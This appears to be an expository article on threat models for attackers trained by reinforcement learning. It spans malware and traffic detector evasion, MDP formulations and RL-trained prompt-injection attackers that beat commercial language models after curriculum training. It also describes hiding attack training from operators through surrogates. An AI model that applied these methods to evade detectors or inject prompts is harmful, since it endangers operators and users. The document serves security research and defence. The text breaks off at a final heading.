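# Threat Models for Attackers Trained by Reinforcement Learning Against Deployed Machine-Learning Models

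## What an RL-trained attacker is and what a threat model states

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In many of these attacks, the attacker leaves a deployed model unchanged and searches for an input on which it fails, such as a malicious program that a virus scanner passes as harmless. People can search by hand, or algorithms can do it automatically. An RL-trained attacker is an algorithm that gets better at the search through reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that brought high numbers. For an RL-trained attacker, that number depends on whether the target, the model under attack, failed.

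Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) built an early RL-trained attacker in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. Their target was a detector that classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign without running them. The attacking program, or agent, started with a malicious file that the detector recognised. It made one change from a fixed list, such as renaming a section of the file or appending bytes to the end, and submitted the result. If the detector still returned "malicious", the reward was 0 and the agent made another change. If it returned "benign", the reward was 10 and the round ended. After ten changes without success, the agent moved on to the next file. It stopped after a total of 50,000 changes.

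The researchers then tested the trained agent on files that neither it nor the detector had seen before, 200 from each of four collections. Counting only files that the detector caught in their original form, the agent evaded it on 24% of files from a general malware collection and 12% of ransomware files. Random changes from the same list evaded it on 23% and 9%, respectively. Learning therefore added rather little to the agent's success, most of which came from the list of changes.

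### How the attacker learns

In RL terms, what the agent observes at a given moment is the state (for the malware agent, 2,350 numbers that describe the file), and each change to the file is an action. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$; it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. One round, from the original file to success or surrender, is an episode. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

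$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Formally this is a Markov decision process, the standard form of an RL problem. The agent starts with no information about which actions work, so it has to explore by trying them. Later it can exploit what it has found, but an agent that stops exploring too early may settle on a mediocre strategy. When the reward comes at the end of a long episode, it is also hard to tell which of the earlier actions earned it. Anderson and colleagues capped their episodes at ten changes partly for this reason.

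Some RL algorithms estimate the value of each action and pick the actions with high estimates. Others, the policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly. In its simplest form a policy-gradient update moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R - b)\Big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, for example the average return so far. Actions in episodes that went better than the baseline become more probable, and actions in episodes that went worse become less so. The gradient runs through the attacker's own network only. The target can be a decision tree, a commercial product or a chatbot behind a web interface, and the update works as long as some response comes back that the attacker can turn into a reward. It does need some variation in that reward: if every attempt fails equally, $R - b$ is zero throughout and the policy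 learns nothing.

Two refinements recur in work on attacks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a single update can move the policy away from the one that collected the data. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in language-model training, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average, so it needs no separately trained value estimate. The choice of algorithm can matter considerably. In the malware study *MERLIN* (2022), an agent trained with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE evaded a commercial antivirus product 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a value-based agent.

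### The parts of a threat model

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a statement of the conditions under which a defence should hold and exactly what it guarantees. They ask for one even in research with no security purpose, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model typically sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, it helps to split the capabilities into permitted actions and a budget, and to state the success criterion separately, because the reward has to be built from it.

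The table lists these parts for the malware agent and for an attack on image classifiers from *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023). A query is one input and the target's response to it.

| Part | Attack on a malware detector | Attack on an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A malicious file that the detector labels benign | A misclassified image, with as small a change and as few queries as possible, despite any defence |
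| Knowledge | Nothing about the detector's features or structure | The form of the inputs and outputs; neither the weights nor whether a defence monitors the queries |
| Permitted actions | Changes meant to preserve the file's format and function | Settings of an existing attack algorithm, and transformations of the image |
| Budget | Ten changes per file, 50,000 in training | 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 queries |
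| Success | The label "benign" within ten changes | The wrong label, with a change no larger than a fixed threshold |

A loose success criterion distorts both the attacker's training and the reported results. The malware agent received a reward whenever the label flipped, whether or not the altered program still worked. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, only eight executed properly. Some of the evasions in their tables may therefore be broken programs, which no attacker would want.

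Attackers' goals extend beyond these two cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts goals by the property the attacker wants to violate: the availability of the system, the integrity of its outputs, or the privacy of its data and parameters. For generative models, it adds misuse, in which the attacker wants to use the system's abilities for a forbidden purpose.

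With language models, it also matters whose intentions the attack overrides. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who prompts the model for something the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who hides an instruction in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that jailbreaks usually aim at content harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, such as by leaking their data or deleting their files.

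Permitted actions depend on the domain too. Research on images usually allows any change below a small bound $\epsilon$, on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows. For malware, the size of the change matters much less than whether the program still does its damage. An attack that breaks the domain's rule does not refute the defence, because it falls outside what the defence was claimed to withstand, though Carlini and colleagues accept that people may learn something useful from it.

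Researchers set different attacker budgets because they ask different questions. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, and they don't consider a defence successful if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cap the number of queries, which suits an operator who wants to know how much effort an attack would take. For either purpose, a success rate is useful only if the attacker's budget is reported with it.

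### Levels of access

An attacker's knowledge of the target has three standard levels, which Nasr and colleagues define by what the attacker can observe. White-box access covers the architecture, parameters, internal states and gradients. Score-based access lets the attacker submit inputs and see the output probabilities, while label-only access shows just the final decision or, for a language model, the finished text. Both count as black-box, and Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for mixed cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Because usage has shifted over the years, it is safer to check what an attacker saw than to trust the label. Anderson and colleagues, for example, called an attack that reads scores "white-box".

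Their own agent shows why. Its reward came from label-only responses, but its description of the file drew on the same features as the detector. The researchers did this for convenience and expected it to make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from its knowledge of the defence. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. An attacker limited to label-only queries may therefore still know which filters stand in front of the model and how they work. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender small secrets if the defender can replace them easily and the attacker cannot extract them through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker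 can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

An attacker with limited access to the target can also train against a surrogate, a substitute model of its own, and then use the learned attack on the target.

### Attacks that resemble it

The phrase "reinforcement learning attack" often refers to an attack on a model trained with RL, such as disturbing the camera image of a robot that learned by trial and error. The attack itself may involve no learning. Both the attacker and the target can also be trained with RL, as when someone trains one game-playing agent to beat another, so a threat model has to specify which side learned and when.

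Many optimisers also query a target repeatedly and improve as they go, but they start over on every new input. By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG, a gradient-based method against language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (fragments of text). An RL-trained attacker ends with a policy rather than a suffix, and it can apply that policy to inputs it never met in training. The simplest way to test whether the policy is useful is to compare it with random actions, as in the comparison for the malware agent.

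A prompted language model can look even more like a learner. It writes an attack, reads the target's reply, and writes a better attack. In the search attack used by Nasr and colleagues, a language model suggests variations on a pool of earlier attempts. In their RL attack, a language model also proposes candidates and receives scores, but GRPO changes its weights as well. What the prompted model learns is stored in its context or in the pool, and is lost with them unless someone saves it. What the RL attacker learns is stored in its weights. The difference may be slight for a defender facing a single session, but it grows when the attacker returns many times, because the RL attacker only has to be trained once.

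### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs the same set of attacks on every system. In an adaptive test, someone designs the attack for a particular system and its defences, or the attack learns from that system. Carlini and colleagues consider static tests necessary but of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons.

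Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. RL was one of four attack methods, alongside gradient descent, search and human attackers, so the result is stronger evidence about adaptive attacks in general than about RL. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which defences that did well on static benchmarks failed in up to 50.0% of cases under adaptive attack. The adaptive runs covered only 40 cases, chosen from a vulnerable subset to save computation, which may explain part of the gap between the static and adaptive results.

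Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order, which is worse for anyone who has to choose between them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of training a language model to ignore injected instructions, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations to those it produces on a clean prompt. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training looked better in static tests. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. The researchers then trained a GRPO attacker against each defended model, and it succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. The ranking reversed, though the sizes of the increases are not comparable because the adaptive runs used a different benchmark from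 those static figures.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adaptive". In the conventional sense, a person who knows the defence modifies the attack to get round it. A self-adaptive attack adjusts its own settings in response to what the target does. For example, if a defence blocks queries that resemble earlier ones, a person has to think of rotating or shifting the image so that successive queries look different. RL can then learn how far and how often to rotate it.

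An attacker may have either property without the other. A clever bypass with badly chosen settings understates the threat, and so does an RL agent whose available actions cannot affect the defence, however long it trains. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think that inventing the controls an attacker adjusts cannot yet be automated. The division between inventing controls and adjusting them is less clear for an attacker that writes free text, because its actions include any argument or disguise that can be put into words.

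The same distinctions bear on adversarial training, the practice of training a model on attacks against it. In its standard form, for a model $h$ with parameters $\phi$, it solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\phi(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most damage to the prediction for input $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that damage. The inner maximum usually can't be computed exactly, so training uses an attack to approximate it. If that attack is weak, the model may not learn to resist stronger ones. Vassilev and colleagues count the method among the most promising mitigations, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

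Anderson and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data, and the agent's evasion rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. They warned that their file-editing software leaves traces, so the retrained detector might partly have learned to recognise the software. They attacked the retrained detector with the old agent, which had learned its policy against the original detector, so the 8% measures resistance only to that policy. An agent trained afresh against the retrained detector might have found other ways to evade it.

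## How a threat model becomes a learning problem

The first step in training an attacker, or in training it again after the detector is retrained, is to turn the threat model into a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states $S$, actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Each entry of the threat model fixes one of these elements or the length of an episode.

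Two attacks on detectors show how this works. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to disguise malicious Android apps from detectors that return only "malicious" or "benign". *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, which disguises malicious network traffic from a detector that passes or drops packets.

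| Threat model | MDP | Android malware | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | State | The app's features, as the attacker's own software extracts them | Packet sizes and the delays between packets |
| Permitted changes | Actions | Add a fragment of harmless code, or submit the app | Change the delay at one packet, or insert a dummy packet |
| Goal and costs | Reward | $H$ for an evasion, −1 for a detection, −1 for each added fragment | The share of packets that newly get through, less penalties for each edit and for weakening the attack |
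| Budget | Episode length | At most $H$ steps | At most $\tau$ edits |
| Target's behaviour | Transitions | The episode ends if the detector returns "benign" | The episode ends early if an edit gets enough packets through |

Knowledge fixes the state because a policy can respond only to what the attacker can see or compute. REPLICANT's attacker does not know which features the target uses, so the agent describes each app with the features of a surrogate and trains against that surrogate. Knowledge also limits the rewards an attacker can calculate. In a white-box version of the attack, the agent sees the target's confidence $f(s)$ that an app is malicious, and its reward is five times the drop in that confidence:

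$$R_{\text{WB}} = 5\,\big(f(s_t) - f(s_{t+1})\big)$$

This agent gets feedback on every change. The label-only agent receives a positive reward only when it succeeds.

The changes that the threat model permits become the agent's actions. REPLICANT's agent first decides whether to submit the app or modify it. If it modifies the app, it picks a code fragment taken from a harmless app. Because the agent chooses when to submit, it can learn to use fewer queries. The malware agent of Anderson and colleagues could not learn this because it submitted the file after every change.

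A domain rule, such as the requirement that a modified attack still work, can be built into either the agent's actions or its reward. REPLICANT only lets its agent add code, so that the malicious behaviour survives whatever the agent does. NetMasquerade's edits can slow a flood of traffic until it no longer overwhelms its target, so its reward includes a penalty that depends on the kind of attack. Unlike a restriction on actions, a penalty still allows the agent to break the rule, and it may do so if the reward for evasion is larger.

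The goal and the costs together make up the reward. For REPLICANT it is

$$R = \begin{cases} H & \text{if the agent submits and the label is "benign"} \\ -1 & \text{if the agent submits and the label is "malicious"} \\ -1 & \text{if the agent modifies the app} \end{cases}$$

Penalties of this kind can also hinder learning. Early in training, detectors catch nearly everything the agent submits, so the agent can learn not to submit at all. McFadden and colleagues therefore force it to submit at every tenth step during training and set the reward for those steps to zero.

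Part of the attacker's budget becomes the episode length. Each NetMasquerade step edits one packet, so a cap on steps also caps the total change to the traffic. REPLICANT's cap covers queries and modifications together, and a separate limit of twenty queries per app applies when the researchers measure success. The MDP does not count the queries an attacker makes during training. Some papers use "budget" differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), it is the largest permitted change to any pixel value, which restricts the changes rather than the number of steps. Strictly speaking, the state in a capped episode should include the number of remaining steps, because an agent should choose differently on its last step than on its first. REPLICANT's state omits this number, so its MDP is an approximation.

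That leaves the target's behaviour, which affects the transitions and usually the reward. In both attacks, the researchers know in advance what an edit does to the app or the traffic, but the attacker doesn't know how the detector will respond.

### The frozen target

Treating the target as part of the environment needs some justification, since it is really a second player with behaviour of its own. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, begin with a two-player Markov game, in which the actions of both players affect what happens next:

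$$M = \big(S,\,(A_\alpha, A_\nu),\,T,\,(R_\alpha, R_\nu)\big)$$

The subscript $\alpha$ marks the attacker and $\nu$ the target. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ now depends on two actions, and each player has a reward function. In general, each player's best policy depends on the other's policy, so neither faces an ordinary MDP.

Now suppose the operator freezes the target, so that its policy $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$ stays the same throughout the attack. The attacker can then average over the target's actions:

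$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

$$r_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\; R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$$

The left-hand sides no longer contain the target's action, so the attacker faces a single-player MDP with states $S$, actions $A_\alpha$, transitions $T_\alpha$ and expected reward $r_\alpha$. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the highest expected return.

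A classifier produces its output after receiving the attacker's input, so its policy also depends on that input. Writing the policy as $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s, a_\alpha)$ in the sums covers this case, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

The attacker usually cannot calculate $T_\alpha$, because even if it fully knew the rules of the game, $T$, it would still need $\pi_\nu$, which is hidden inside the target. But it can take an action and observe the result, which gives it a sample from $T_\alpha$. Ordinary RL algorithms need only such samples, and many never estimate the transition function.

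Gleave and colleagues point out that in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model is frozen during a single attack session, and add that freezing gives attackers time to find inputs that validation missed. Freezing therefore makes a system more dependable for ordinary users but also gives an attacker a stable problem to learn.

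*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) applies the reduction to games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves that several attackers who each see only part of the state can also treat a fixed target as part of the environment, although they still have to coordinate with one another using incomplete information. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues extend the argument to a defence that monitors incoming queries. If the defence follows a fixed rule, the attacker can include it in the transitions along with the model.

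Solving the resulting MDP gives a best response, the policy that does best against this particular target. It doesn't have to be good at anything else. Some of the game-playing agents that Gleave and colleagues trained, for instance, beat their opponents by falling over in ways that made the opponents play badly. The reduction puts the attacker's problem in the form that RL algorithms are built to solve, but it doesn't guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the best response within a realistic number of queries.

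### A payment filter

The penalties in a threat model can change the outcome. Suppose a filter answers "approve" or "decline" to each payment, and an attacker wants it to approve a fraudulent one. Approval adds 1 to the attacker's reward, and each query subtracts 0.1. The operator has frozen the filter.

The attacker can submit the payment at once, which succeeds 20% of the time. Alternatively, it can follow a learned policy that sends two probes, adjusts the payment according to the answers, and then submits it. The second policy uses three queries in all and succeeds 60% of the time. As an MDP, the state consists of the answers so far, the actions are the possible probes and the final submission, and an episode lasts at most three steps. Without discounting, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and uses $n$ queries at a cost of $c$ each has the value

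$$V = p - cn$$

| Policy | Success | Queries | Value at $c = 0.1$ | Value at $c = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit at once | 20% | 1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Probe twice, then submit | 60% | 3 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

When each query costs 0.1, the learned policy is worth three times as much as submitting at once. With these numbers, both policies break even at 0.2. At 0.25, both lose money and the learned policy loses more, so the attacker does best not to attack. The filter makes the same mistakes at 0.1 and 0.25, so a test that reported only the 60% success rate would give the same result at both prices.

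Whether a learned attacker can show this depends on its reward. REPLICANT gives a reward of $H$ for success in an episode of at most $H$ steps, so that every successful episode has a positive return. This reward is suitable for testing whether an agent can evade a detector and how efficiently, which is REPLICANT's purpose. It doesn't show whether the attack would be worthwhile for a criminal, because that would require a reward based on realistic prices.

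The table also leaves out the cost of learning the policy. If training takes 1,000 queries at 0.1 each, it costs 100, less the value of any approvals during training. The learned policy earns 0.2 more per payment than submitting immediately, so the attacker needs up to 500 payments to recover the training cost, and training would not be worthwhile for a single payment.

### Optimal attacks and optimal defences

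The reduction leaves open how hard the attacker's MDP is to solve. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a target that is itself an RL agent acting in some environment. Their attacker sits between the two and can interfere at four points in each round:

1. The environment enters a state $s$, which the attacker may replace with $s^\dagger$.
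2. The environment produces an observation $o$, which the attacker may replace with $o^\dagger$ before the target sees it.
3. The target chooses an action $a$, which the attacker may replace with $a^\dagger$.
4. The environment produces a reward $r$, which the attacker may replace with $r^\dagger$.

Each replacement must come from a set of feasible manipulations. For example, an altered camera image might have to look like the original, or the attacker might have no access to the rewards. The attacker has its own reward function $g(s, a, r)$, which it sets to $-r$ to do as much harm as possible. To make the target behave in a certain way, it instead sets $g = 1$ whenever the target takes the desired action.

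Each round contains up to four decisions, and a later one may depend on what happened earlier in the round. McMahan and colleagues deal with this by putting the round's history into the state. The attacker's state is first $s$, then $(s, o)$, then $(s, o, a)$ and finally $(s, o, a, r)$, after which it can forget the round and start again. They call the result a meta-MDP. The target's policy $\pi$ appears in it as one of the transitions. If the attacker shows the target the observation $o^\dagger$, the probability that the target responds with $a$ is

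$$\overline{P}\big((s, o^\dagger, a) \mid (s, o),\, o^\dagger\big) = \pi(a \mid o^\dagger)$$

The attacker collects a reward only at every fourth step of the meta-MDP, so the discount factor becomes $\gamma^{1/4}$, which keeps the discount per round the same.

The best policy in the meta-MDP is the best attack on that target. The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original environment, provided that the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot alter them. An attacker who knows the environment and the target's policy can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, and one who knows neither can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples. If the environment and the target's policy both have a linear structure, in which feature vectors determine the probabilities, the meta-MDP is linear too. Its dimension is at most one more than the larger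 of theirs, and standard algorithms for linear problems can solve it.

These are strong results, but "polynomial" here means polynomial in a size that includes the number of states. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has more than 3,000 pixel values per image. With 256 levels per value, there are over $256^{3000}$ possible images, and a polynomial in a number that large is useless in practice. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their agents adjust three or four settings of an existing attack instead of individual pixels. McMahan and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees every state, observation, action and reward as it occurs, far more than a customer of a commercial model would see.

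The defender has a harder task. The attacker optimises against one fixed policy, while the defender has to choose a policy knowing that the attacker will then find the best response to it. Preparing for a known attack is not enough, because other attackers may use other methods, and an attacker could even announce a false method to lure the defender into a bad policy. Game theorists call a game in which one side commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game. If $\mathrm{BR}(\pi)$ is the set of best attacks on $\pi$, and $V_1^{\pi,\nu}$ is what the defender earns with policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$, the defender wants

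$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\nu}$$

If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof considers an attacker with only one feasible manipulation in each state, which always hides the same part of the state. A defence against every permitted attacker must also handle this one, which requires acting well on incomplete information, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

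The problem becomes manageable without attacks on observations. If the defender sees the true state and the task has a fixed number of rounds, it can work backwards from the last round, finding the attacker's best response to each possible action and then choosing the action that leaves the defender best off. The rewards must meet the same condition as for attacks. McMahan and colleagues illustrate the method on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent must reach the far corner without stepping into lava. The undefended agent earned 3 without interference and −100, 0 and −160 under three kinds of attack. The defended agent still earned 3 under attack because it took a route between the two regions where the attacker could act. The example favors the defender, since a safe route existed and the defender knew where the dangerous regions were.

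Someone who sends a doctored image or prompt to a deployed model changes what the model observes, which resembles the hard case more than the easy one. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular filter may still be easy to defend, but it gives a reason to doubt that anyone will find a general method for computing optimal defences.

### Where the reduction fails

The derivation assumed that the target's policy stays fixed and that the state contains everything the target's answer depends on. Either assumption can fail for a real target.

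**Retrained targets.** The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the transitions and rewards of a standard MDP do not change. When an operator retrains the target, $T_\alpha$ changes and the attacker's experience becomes outdated. If retraining the payment filter reduces the three-query policy's success rate to 20%, then with a penalty of 0.1 per query the policy's value falls from 0.3 to −0.1, and an attacker who keeps using it is worse off than one who never trained.

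If retraining is rare, the attacker can treat each version as a new frozen target and train again. This stops working when the target learns from the attack itself, because each query then affects the target's later behaviour and the two are playing a game again. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies a learner whose opponent may respond to the whole history of the learner's policies. It measures the learner by policy regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what it could have earned with the best fixed sequence of policies in hindsight, given how the opponent would have reacted to that sequence. By this measure, a query that gets approved can still be a mistake if the filter learns from it to decline many later queries.

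**Targets with memory.** A filter that becomes stricter after several declines may approve a payment on Monday and decline an identical one on Tuesday. The payment is then not a complete state, because it doesn't determine the probabilities of what happens next. McMahan and colleagues restore the MDP by adding the target's memory to the attacker's state. This works for any finite memory but makes the problem larger. A memory of the last 20 yes-or-no answers has $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible values.

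Often the attacker cannot see this memory, especially if other customers' queries also affect it. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Instead of the true state, the attacker uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the target might be in. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues show that a defence with memory still reduces to an MDP over beliefs, as long as its rule for using the memory stays fixed. In practice, researchers approximate the belief by giving the policy a record of recent observations or a neural network with its own memory. The reduction is then only approximate, and the attacker has more to learn.

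**Random answers.** The reduction can still hold when the target answers at random. The policy $\pi_\nu$ in the derivation gives probabilities, and Gleave and colleagues explicitly allow a random policy. But randomness means that learning requires more queries. If the filter approves a certain kind of payment half the time, an estimate of that rate from 25 queries has a standard error of 10 percentage points. At a penalty of 0.1 per query, the estimate reduces the attacker's reward by 2.5, less the value of any approvals, and it may still be too rough to choose between two similar payments. The reduction fails if the operator changes the probabilities during the attack. If the system draws one of several filters at the start of a session and keeps it, the draw is a hidden part of the state, and the attacker faces a POMDP.

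Researchers often overlook these conditions. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers that apply deep RL to security, for attack or defence. Only 27 specified their MDP completely. Seventeen modelled the task incorrectly, for example by treating unrelated decisions as if each led to the next, and 20 clearly failed to account for information hidden from the agent.

The reviewers tested how much such errors matter on an existing agent that looks for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser. The agent's state used a single feature for several different HTML tags, so it could not distinguish between inputs that had different effects. Giving each tag its own feature raised the number of features from 47 to 53 and the average share of flaws found over 20 runs from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals (59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%)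 overlap considerably, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, anyone who had used the original agent to judge a website's security would probably have underestimated what an attacker could find.

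## What the attacker can observe and what an attack costs

Even with a complete and accurate MDP, an attacker can learn only from what the target returns. If the target returns scores, the attacker can reward every change that makes a detector less certain, but if it returns only labels, the attacker may have to make several good changes in a row by chance before getting its first reward. Some attacks can't run on labels alone. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) gives the example of an earlier RL attack on classifiers that calculates its reward from confidence values.

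A target that acts in many steps, such as a language model that reads email and uses a browser, can reveal more than a score. A full record of its reasoning and actions shows whether it detected an injected instruction, whether it considered following it, and when it decided not to. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a simulator that gives the company's own attacker this record, which outsiders don't get. An attacker with that much feedback may find weaknesses in far fewer queries than an outsider would need, so a threat model should state which responses the attacker sees and how many.

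An attacker that sees only labels can still get frequent rewards. When attacking an image classifier, it can start with a picture that already has the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original image, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label. The attacker can measure the remaining distance itself, so it can reward every reduction. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use several rewards of this kind. This method doesn't work for malware or prompts, because a file halfway between a harmless program and a malicious one usually does nothing.

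### Why rare successes stall training

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often an attacker learns anything from yes-or-no rewards. With GRPO and similar methods, a group of $K$ attempts at the same task is useful only if some succeed and others fail. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is

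$$\Lambda_K = 1 - (1-p)^K - p^K$$

Yin and colleagues average this over all the training tasks. For a single task and groups of eight, it gives the following values:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with something to learn from | Queries per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

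An attacker that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 queries to get one useful group of attempts, and that group probably contains one success and seven failures. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a language model to write prompt injections, notes that a failure rules out one phrasing but gives little information about what would work, while a success exposes a specific weakness. Its training method gives rare successes extra weight and encourages the attacker to keep varying its attempts. *RIPRAG* (2025), whose attack plants documents in the collection a question-answering system searches, reports the same difficulty early in training, when the policy gradient nearly vanishes.

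Putting extra weight on successes can't help an attacker that never succeeds. Yin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to attack GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra on a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases. They used PISmith's method and RL-Hammer, which trains against a weak and a strong target together. Both methods ended with a 0% success rate against both models.

They then trained the same attacker on easier targets first, with the same algorithm and data. It trained against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, and finally GPT-5.6-Terra. Given ten attempts per case, it succeeded against Terra in 45.0% of cases (18.3% of single attempts). Without the stage on Luna, the figure was 1.6%. An attacker that trained on GPT-5-nano before Luna succeeded against Luna in 87.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for one that began with GPT-4o-mini.

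Training against an easy target helps only if the attacker learns enough to succeed occasionally against the next one. Yin and colleagues check this with little compute by freezing the attacker before each stage and testing whether it ever succeeds against the next target. *Learning to Inject* (2026) instead rewards partial progress by comparing each attempt with the best one so far.

Testers should check that an attacker received some reward during training before they treat a success rate of zero as evidence of robustness. A tester who only trained an attacker directly on Terra would have reported that RL attacks failed completely, although the same attacker succeeded in nearly half the cases when trained in a different order.

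### Where the attacker trains

An attacker may need many thousands of queries to learn a policy but only a few to use it. It can also learn the policy on one model and use it on another. It can train on the live target, on a surrogate, or in a simulator that runs a copy or an imitation of the target.

| Place of training | What the attacker needs | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Live target | Access for the whole training run, and a target that stays the same | All the queries, including how many the target flags and how closely they resemble each other |
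| Surrogate | A substitute that makes similar mistakes | Nothing before the attack, unless the attacker queried the target to build the surrogate |
| Simulator | A copy or close imitation of the target and of the systems around it | Nothing on the live system before the attack |

Training on the live target gives the attacker the most accurate feedback, but it also gives the operator the most chances to intervene. An operator who blocks the account, changes the model or returns false answers can spoil the training run before the attacker gains anything from it.

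An attacker can hide its training by using a surrogate model, but the surrogate will differ somewhat from the target. McFadden and colleagues train the surrogate on different data from the target, and it may also have a different design or use different features. They find that a policy learned on a surrogate transfers better than finished malware samples that fooled it. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, one commercial model effectively served as a surrogate for others. The attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against.

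Some attackers mix the two approaches. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* describes attacks that keep querying the target to update the surrogate. This makes the surrogate more accurate, but the operator can see the queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that a surrogate trained on the target's own labels needs examples of content the target rejects, so the attacker has to submit some of that content.

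A simulator suits a developer best, because the developer has the target and knows which tools and filters surround it. An outsider can build an imitation inbox or website but usually has to call the real model through its public interface. The attacked product's operator may then see nothing unusual, but the company that runs the model can still see the training queries.

### When training pays for itself

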